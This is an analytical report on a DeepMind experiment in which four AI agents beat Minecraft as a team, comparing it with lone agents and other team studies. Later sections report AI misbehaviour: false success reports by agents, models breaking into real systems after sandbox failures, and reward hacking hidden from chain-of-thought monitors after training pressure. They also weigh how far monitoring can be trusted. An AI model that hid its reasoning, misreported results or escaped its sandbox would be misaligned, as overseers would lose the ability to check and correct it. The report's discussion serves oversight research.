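Comparing the team with a lone agent would show the whole effect of having teammates. The four agents each played for 27 hours and 14 minutes, or about 109 player-hours in total. A fair test of speed would stop the lone agent after 27 hours, and a fair test of efficiency would let it play for 109.

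A run with four players and no chat would show how much the messages helped. Some coordination would remain, because the players could still walk through each other's portals and open each other's chests. Another four-player run, with chat but no shared notes, would show whether the agents needed a record of lessons that no longer fit in their limited contexts.

The researchers could also compare the team with four agents working alone in separate worlds, counting only the first to finish. Those agents would have four chances to win but no way to coordinate. If they did as well as the team, the team's advantage would have come from the extra attempts.

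Each version would need many runs. Faldor and colleagues write that this was their first launch, so they did not pick the best of several, but a setup that succeeds only one time in twenty can also succeed on its first try. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives some reason to worry about luck. It tested four setups, from a single agent to a team of seven, on command-line tasks. In every setup, the agents consistently solved fewer than half of the tasks they solved at least once.

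The price of the tokens is unlikely to have been the obstacle. The players generated 16 million tokens, including 4 million of written reasoning. An agent resends its context with each call, so 91% of the 1.35 billion input tokens were cached text that the model had already processed, which customers get at a discount. Faldor and colleagues estimate that the play up to the win would cost a customer about $520 at Gemini 4 Argon's introductory list price and $1,040 at the standard one. For the whole session, including the Observer and a day of activity after the win, the estimates are $810 and $1,620. Google's own cost of running the model may be quite different.

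Suppose the team wins 90% of the time and a lone agent 50%. By a standard formula, researchers need about 20 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If every run cost $520, the 40 runs would cost $20,800. They would also need a lot of computer time, since each lasts a day or more, but they could run in parallel.

### A lone agent with 37 tools

An AI system does not need a team to finish Minecraft. The closest comparison with a lone agent comes from outside DeepMind, in a community project called Mine AI MCP. On 15 September 2026, a month before DeepMind's report, a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 killed the Ender Dragon on Normal difficulty, one step above Easy.

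But Claude Opus 5 played through 37 high-level Minecraft tools, while DeepMind's agents had only the Mineflayer library and its route-finding plugin. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of this kind, on the paper's own Minecraft platform, that lets an agent give four logs to a named player with one command. In plain Mineflayer, the agent would have to write code that finds the player, walks there, looks for the logs in the inventory and drops them. Ready-made tools spare an agent much of this programming, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake.

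The two runs differ in the model, the tools, the difficulty and the number of players. Claude Opus 5 succeeded despite playing on Normal difficulty, but it may have done so because of its tools or because it is better at the game. Two runs aren't enough to separate these effects, and comparing their times wouldn't help.

The September run also explains why DeepMind worded its claim to be first so carefully. Faldor and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the "first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents" using only the standard Mineflayer library, with no world scouted in advance and no other game-specific tools written by humans. Without those conditions the claim would be false, because Claude Opus 5 had already killed the dragon.

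In a second community project, a planner and a separate model for choosing actions beat the dragon on Peaceful difficulty. That system played in a fixed world known to speedrunners, who compete to finish the game as fast as possible. DeepMind's conditions for the record exclude this project too, but none of those conditions concerns teamwork. The record is for winning with so little human-written help, and a lone agent under the same conditions could have set it.

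### Teams in controlled experiments

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of ablation that DeepMind's run lacks. The researchers built ALEM, a survival game with exploration, crafting, trading and combat, and tested 13 models in it. All the agents on a team used the same model, as in DeepMind's run. The game gives a base score for ordinary progress and a coordination score for achievements such as mining a block together or finishing a job that a teammate has started.

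The researchers tested the best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best open one, Gemma 4 31B, on the hardest setting, removing one feature at a time. Scores in the table are percentages of the maximum.

| Feature removed | Gemini, coordination | Gemini, base | Gemma, coordination | Gemma, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
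| Reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

(Gemini's reasoning could only be reduced, whereas Gemma's could be switched off.)

Without messages, Gemini's coordination score in ALEM fell by 70% and Gemma's by 57%, while their base scores changed much less and in opposite directions, so messages matter for tasks that need several agents. But a single Minecraft player can do everything needed to kill the dragon, which makes the game more like ALEM's base tasks than those that need several agents. If the comparison holds, a team without messages might have coordinated far worse in Minecraft and still killed the dragon.

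Good players don't necessarily make a good team. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score of the 13 models, 11.8%, but its coordination score was only 4.2%, less than half that of a much smaller Gemma model. Four strong individuals could therefore win at Minecraft while coordinating rather badly. Tessera and colleagues also found that agents were better at handovers, where one can finish what another began a little earlier, than at acting at the same moment. The Minecraft team used a handover when it passed pearls through a chest, and the timing had hours of slack.

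White and colleagues tested teams in Minecraft with their benchmark MineCollab, a set of cooking, crafting and building tasks that need at least two agents. They ran it in 2025 on models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In one version of the cooking tasks, an agent that has to bake a cake gets the recipe for a baked potato, and its teammate gets the recipe for the cake. They can succeed only by explaining the steps to each other. In cooking or crafting tasks, having to pass on detailed plans cut success by more than 15%.

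DeepMind's players rarely faced this problem, because they all knew the recipes and mostly had to tell each other short facts such as a location, a danger or a deadline. A game with rules that only one player knew would have been a much harder test of coordination by text.

MineCollab's teams also got worse as they grew. Success fell from as much as 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five. Agents cooked the same dish twice, competed for the furnace and, in the building tasks, tore down walls that a teammate had just put up. DeepMind's team had four agents, but its performance did not collapse. Gemini 4 Argon is far more capable than the models MineCollab tested, and its players had a whole world to spread out in.

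### When one agent beats a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* is the most direct comparison of lone agents and teams. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave each the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The newest of the nine models they used were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Teams did best on financial analysis, where agents can look into news, company filings and other sources at the same time. A lone agent scored 34.9%, a team of peers 60.9% and a team with a leader 63.1%. On PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting problems, the lone agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and every kind of team did worse. Peers managed 33.2%, a team with a leader 28.2%, and agents that didn't communicate 17%.

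One PlanCraft problem was to make a diorite wall. A lone agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite in the grid and crafted the wall. A team with a leader assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, since any agent could look up the recipe instantly and see the inventory, and the team used much of its budget on messages about a three-step task.

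These results don't carry over directly to DeepMind's run, because the researchers gave teams and lone agents the same total budget, so a team's members had to share the rounds of reasoning that a lone agent had to itself. DeepMind's team had no such limit, and four players could use roughly four times as many tokens per hour as one. The experiment tested whether a team is a good use of a fixed budget, but someone watching the Minecraft run may only want to know whether four players finish sooner.

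The Minecraft players also used very few tokens on chat. Even if all 229 messages had been 256 characters long, they would have come to about 15,000 tokens, assuming four characters per token, or about a thousandth of what the players generated. Their notes and their reasoning about what teammates were doing would add to that total. Peers in the experiment used 263% more computation than a lone agent. If heavy communication held those teams back, DeepMind's players mostly avoided that problem.

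Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) offers an even sharper contrast. It describes 50 agents on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whose goal was to build a thriving civilization in a survival Minecraft world. In three hours they sent about 5,900 messages, or 39 per agent per hour, compared with two in DeepMind's run. They set up a ration ledger, permits and appointed operators, and spent most of their time in crowded shelters, short of food.

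After a first night with 22 deaths, the 50 agents avoided risk, even though they lost only the items they carried when they died. They died 34 times in all, or about once per agent every four and a half hours of play. DeepMind's players died about 25 times as often and kept going back to the dragon. The two runs had different models, team sizes and goals, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of communication. But a clear goal and a willingness to die for it may have helped DeepMind's team at least as much as its members' messages to each other.

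*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also suggests that teams lose their advantage once a lone agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room to improve and coordination still takes effort. Nobody has measured how often a lone Gemini 4 Argon agent would kill the dragon. The threshold is also a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results.

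### Where four players saved time

Minecraft is partly like the financial analysis and partly like the diorite wall. A formula from computing called Amdahl's law describes such mixtures. If a share *f* of a lone player's time goes to work that *n* players can divide perfectly, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the team is faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Four players can finish at most 1.6 times as fast as one if half of the work can be divided, and 3.1 times as fast if nine tenths can. These limits assume that coordination takes no time, so a real team will do worse.

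The run's timeline gives a rough estimate of the time teamwork saved. The three Enderman hunters finished collecting their 15 pearls about 2 hours and 24 minutes after getting the first one, which adds up to a little over seven hours of hunting among them. A lone player would need only 12 pearls, but at the same pace would spend almost six hours collecting them, on top of the long struggle to bring home the powder.

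Another estimate comes from the ten End crystals, six of which gyldenia destroyed. If that took the whole 4 hours and 40 minutes, a lone player at the same pace would have needed about three more hours to destroy the other four.

A lone player would have needed about nine more hours than the team's 27 to do these two jobs as well, which would make the team about 1.3 times as fast as one player. This estimate is crude because it leaves out the first two hours, when four players could easily work in parallel, and the protection players get when a dragon has several targets to attack. It also assumes that a lone player would have had the same luck.

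However, some of the team's best coordination solved problems that a lone player wouldn't have had. All four players had to die within six minutes to empty the End and reset the stuck dragon, whereas a lone player could have emptied it by dying once. gyldenia's warning about crafting spared three teammates from working out the same fix, which a lone agent would have had to find only once. gyldenia also caught janesick's false report before it could mislead the team, a risk that a lone agent wouldn't have faced. The rescue of the twelve eyes was urgent partly because a nearby teammate kept the despawn timer running.

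Having more players also didn't help much during the seven hours in the End before the team's plan accounted for the crystals. Four agents are more likely than one to notice a flaw in a plan, but the advantage is smaller if they are copies of one model and read the same notes. A lone agent might have taken longer to think of the crystals, or might have thought of them on the first day.

### Children, prior knowledge and Easy difficulty

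An obvious objection to the achievement is that children finish Minecraft too, often alone. Faldor and colleagues give two human times for comparison. The median time for the main story on the website HowLongToBeat is 45 hours, and the speedrun record in a random world is under seven minutes. The team took 27 hours, which is faster than an ordinary player but far slower than an expert.

Neither comparison is quite fair. Many people who take 45 hours spend some of that time building houses, while the agents' only goal was to kill the dragon. The agents' 27 hours amount to 109 player-hours, more than twice the human median. However, their characters had a program running for only about 44 of those 109 hours, whereas even a child playing the game can react to the dragon immediately.

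The agents also had help that a child playing Minecraft doesn't get, such as the coordinates of hidden ore and automatic route-finding, and they played on Easy difficulty. Faldor and colleagues list all of these as limitations of their result.

The model's prior knowledge of the game is probably the most important limit on how far teamwork explains the result. The researchers write that the run doesn't test whether an agent can play a game it has never seen. The importance of prior knowledge is clear from Dreamer, an earlier system that learned by trial and error. It needed about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, according to Scientific American, while an expert human takes 20 to 30 minutes. DeepMind's team of agents had diamonds within two hours.

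The same article quotes Jeff Clune, a co-author of the earlier Minecraft system Video PreTraining, as calling the Ender Dragon an even bigger target for AI than diamonds. In 2022 MineDojo, a platform for Minecraft research, listed killing the dragon from a bare-handed start among its "moonshot" goals. The objection about children therefore understates how hard the game has been for machines, which had to learn what a child picks up from a screen and a few videos. But the objection is reasonable about teamwork, because most of what made the dragon reachable in 2026, above all a model that knows the game and can program, would also have been available to a lone agent.

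## What DeepMind wanted to learn before AI teams do real work

Faldor and colleagues write that the run tests whether general-purpose coding agents that were not built for Minecraft can work as a team towards one goal for more than a day. In discussing its limitations, they describe the test more narrowly, as whether such agents can turn what they already know about the game into working programs and teamwork. They did not set out to measure whether four players do better than one.

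DeepMind's researchers also think that a game in which they can inspect every move offers a chance to learn how teams of agents behave "before they are trusted with real-world tasks". They say that software engineering and office work require the same kind of long coding and coordination, and that agents will need these skills to work reliably alongside people.

The win answers the test question because one success proves that a team can do the task, though it doesn't show how often. The link to real work is a prediction that the run didn't test. To check it, researchers would have to give several teams both a game and a software project and see whether the teams that did well at one also did well at the other.

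Faldor and colleagues describe what they found in the records about how teams coordinate, without setting hypotheses in advance. They could have predicted, for example, that a warning in the chat would make teammates less likely to die from the same danger, and decided beforehand which deaths to count. Starting with description is normal, but anyone who looks through 229 messages for good teamwork will probably find some. Google has also run 180 controlled experiments on lone agents and teams, aimed at helping businesses decide which arrangement suits a task (Fortune, 2025).

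The run is strong evidence of persistence but rather weaker evidence of a coherent plan. Faldor and colleagues are generous when they write that winning took a coherent plan across "thousands of dependent steps", since their own timeline has thirteen. The players did write 2,783 programs, but they worked in parallel much of the time, more than a fifth of the programs failed, and the team spent seven hours in the End before its plan took account of the healing crystals.

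### What the researchers could see and stop

Researchers can see every step more easily in a game than in most workplaces, because everything happens on one server. A player could change the world only by sending a program through the client. The server saved each program and its output, the chat, and a log of deaths and advancements. The researchers could watch on a live dashboard and pause or stop the run at any time.

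The programs had little power outside the game. Each program could control only its own agent's character. It could also load the built-in modules of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and these normally include tools for contacting other computers. Faldor and colleagues report that no program made a network request, so we can't tell from this whether the client would have blocked one.

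The agents' own cloud machines were much less confined, with a shell and web search. The records that Faldor and colleagues list don't include shell commands or searches, so they may miss some of the work behind the agents' visible steps in the game. For example, between two programs, an agent could have looked up how to destroy an End crystal.

A team of agents with a shell and an internet connection needs a record of its network traffic as well as of its moves in the game, because sandboxes have failed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions called the setting a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies'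 systems during tests. Nothing like this happened in the Minecraft run, where the agents had no reason to attack anything.

Recorded steps may also go unread. The team ran a new program every 35 seconds on average, too fast for one person to follow on a dashboard, let alone for 27 hours. The players generated about 16 million tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 800 hours to read them. (Both figures were calculated for this report.) So somebody has to choose which parts to read, or let software choose.

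The researchers never needed to use the pause, so they couldn't observe how the agents would respond to it. The six server restarts were the closest equivalent, stopping the world for about 20 minutes in total, and the team carried on after each. Pausing is also unusually safe in Minecraft, because the world can stop along with the players. If someone pauses an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, customers keep placing orders while the records stay split between two places. A team doing that kind of work needs safe stopping points, which its designers have to plan in advance.

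### Reading the model's reasoning

The game's records show what the players did, but often not why. When janesick's program reported twelve blaze powder that had just been lost, the most likely cause was careless code, but in principle an agent could post the same message to hide a loss. The model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts, could help distinguish carelessness from concealment. The players produced about 4 million tokens of it, but Faldor and colleagues quote none and do not mention it in their list of records.

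Safety researchers consider this text very important. TNW (2026) reports that around forty of them, including some at OpenAI and Google, described the chance to monitor it as new and fragile in a July 2025 position paper. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) of DeepMind credit their safety team with moving the field away from the belief that a chain of thought is often unfaithful.

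Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), has since given an example of how this can go wrong. It involves reward hacking, which is specification gaming during training, where the model scores well without doing the task properly. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put pressure on the chain of thought itself. By the end, words associated with hacking had become 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking had become 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%.

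Someone looking for hacks in the reasoning could therefore have found at most 89 out of 100 at the start and only 64 at the end. In a comparable run where the thoughts weren't visible, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had taught it to leave them out. Dragan and Popa (2026) write in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the penalty was applied to the reasoning by accident, and that the result illustrates why Google does not penalize what its models write there. They also report that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

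If DeepMind's researchers read the players' reasoning and found no plan to cheat, that would be some evidence that there was none, because Google tries not to shape this text in training. It wouldn't be conclusive, because Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their chain of thought, and a model with more control could leave more out. Having this ability doesn't show that any Gemini model hides its plans.

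A team gives a monitor more to compare than a lone agent does. An agent writes its reasoning for itself, its chat for teammates and its programs for the server. If an agent mentions a loss in its reasoning and reports a success in chat ten seconds later, the monitor has found a discrepancy worth investigating, even if the agent's teammates can't notice it.

### Where the game is easier than a job

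The players could fail and try again. If a single error had ended the game, and each of the thirteen steps had taken one program with the run's 78% success rate, the team would have had about a 4% chance of finishing. With unlimited retries, the team would always finish, using an average of 1.3 programs per step. The real steps took far more programs than that, but it is still true that an agent that recovers well from errors can win at Minecraft without being reliable.

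Many jobs include actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or paying the wrong supplier. Suppose that each program a team runs has a one in a thousand chance of doing serious and permanent damage. Over 2,783 programs, the chance of at least one such accident is 94%. To keep it below 1%, the risk per program would have to be less than about one in 277,000. These calculations and those in the paragraph above are this report's own, and they treat programs as independent. We can learn almost nothing about risks that small from the Minecraft run, because the players had no reason to avoid them.

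The goal was also unusually clear, because one line in the server log shows whether the dragon is dead. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, DeepMind's Moufarek and Bolton (2026) point out that the real world has no scores or rule books. Google Cloud gives an example from teams of agents that made short films. One team's narrator spoke 108 words a minute instead of the planned 130, and the film ran a minute too long. Another team had a similar problem but decided that the slow delivery suited its character, a 68-year-old projectionist. That may have been a good artistic decision or an excuse for leaving a fault in place, and we can't determine which from a log.

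All four players ran on the same model and had the same goal, so a false message could only be a mistake. In an office, the people and agents who send messages may have different aims, and even well-meant advice can be wrong. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports that DeepMind tested the effect of bad advice on that earlier model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, its pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0% when the user suggested a plausible but wrong method. A warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. The advice came from a user, whom a model has more reason to obey than a teammate, and Argon may resist it better. Still, the habit of acting at once on a message, which saved the twelve Eyes of Ender, would be dangerous in a team that an outsider could write to.

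Finally, the agents had nobody to harm except each other. They built a portal in the middle of a village without asking, which was fine because the game's software controls the villagers. A software team may need permission from users before changing a shared system. Nobody in the Minecraft run could give or refuse permission, so we don't know whether the agents would have asked for it.

### Teams already at work

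Google gave real tasks to teams of agents before the Minecraft run. On 31 August 2026, six weeks before the Minecraft paper, Google (2026) published results from Teamwork, a framework in which agents collaborate and criticize each other's work for hours or days. Teamwork is part of Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, and the teams ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The teams solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, with proofs of more than 40 pages that the proof checker Lean verified. Others concerned ways of splitting certain matrices into simpler ones, and guarantees for quantization, which shrinks a language model by storing its numbers less precisely. The teams also scored 71% on TCSBench, a benchmark for theoretical computer science.

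In engineering, they built a processor simulator from scratch. It imitates a chip that uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, clock cycle by clock cycle, including how modern chips run instructions out of order to save time. The simulator boots xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, to the command prompt. Its timing differs from real hardware by 0.71%.

Teams also contributed code to open-source libraries. In Eigen, a linear algebra library, they added faster routines that apply one instruction to several numbers at once. They doubled insertion speed and cut memory use by a quarter in ParlayHash, a library for hash tables that many threads can use at once.

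These results are more useful than killing the dragon in Minecraft, and they show that real work can also have an objective test. Lean accepts or rejects a proof no matter how confident whoever wrote it is, and a simulator's timing can be checked against the hardware. A short film is harder to judge objectively. Even an objective test can miss problems, since a speed measurement won't show whether a faster library has also become harder to maintain.

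Google's short announcement contains almost nothing about how the agents worked together. It doesn't mention how often they misled each other, how they divided a proof, or whether a lone agent could have done the same. Faldor and colleagues describe such things in detail, but for a task with no practical value. The most informative study would provide a complete record of a team building something people need.

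The model used in the Minecraft run was also in use elsewhere by then. On 13 October, two days before DeepMind reported the run, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use it. The phrase "before they are trusted" therefore can't mean before anyone uses such agents. A study like this can still help people decide how much to let teams of agents do unsupervised and which records to keep.

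### Which lessons carry over

The habits most likely to carry over to real work are those that don't depend on the game. A coding agent can make the same mistake auratian made with its false announcement if it writes a script that posts "tests passed" whatever the outcome. In both cases, the agent should check the result before reporting it. The message that saved the eyes included a place and a deadline, so bulicame could act without asking anything. An agent that finds a failing server should likewise name the server and say how long the others have to respond.

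The delays in reading messages will probably also occur in software work, and they may be longer there because a single action, such as running tests, may take an hour.

It is more doubtful that leaderless planning would work outside the game. It worked in Minecraft partly because it hardly mattered who did what, and because nobody needed authority to act. Four agents with access to a company's bank account need a rule about who may approve a payment, even if they would always agree. The agents' way of learning also depended on the game. They learned how the dragon behaved by dying to it 69 times, and few employers would let a team learn about their systems through repeated failure.

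The agents also started with their model's knowledge of the recipes and the usual route to the dragon, an advantage that a new job may not offer. A company's software has rules that exist only in its code and its employees' heads. Mineflayer also gave the agents the exact position of every nearby block, while someone investigating a fault in a large system often has to infer what is happening from incomplete measurements.

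Researchers could close some of these gaps within Minecraft. The game has a Hardcore mode in which a dead character can't come back. At the run's average death rate, all four characters would be dead after about 23 minutes, long before the team lit its first portal. This report's estimate assumes that deaths occur at random and that the agents would take no more care than before. A Hardcore run would show whether the agents can be careful when an error is permanent. Researchers could also secretly give one player a different goal, or let the agents play among people whose houses they must not damage.

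DeepMind plans to move towards such conditions in another game. Moufarek and Bolton describe a partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of people trade, form alliances and fight in one shared universe. They want to study agents that must negotiate and compete as well as cooperate, and that must plan over weeks or months. The research starts in an offline copy of EVE Online with no live players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game whose rules can change, to study how people and agents get along. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself only once their abilities are mature.
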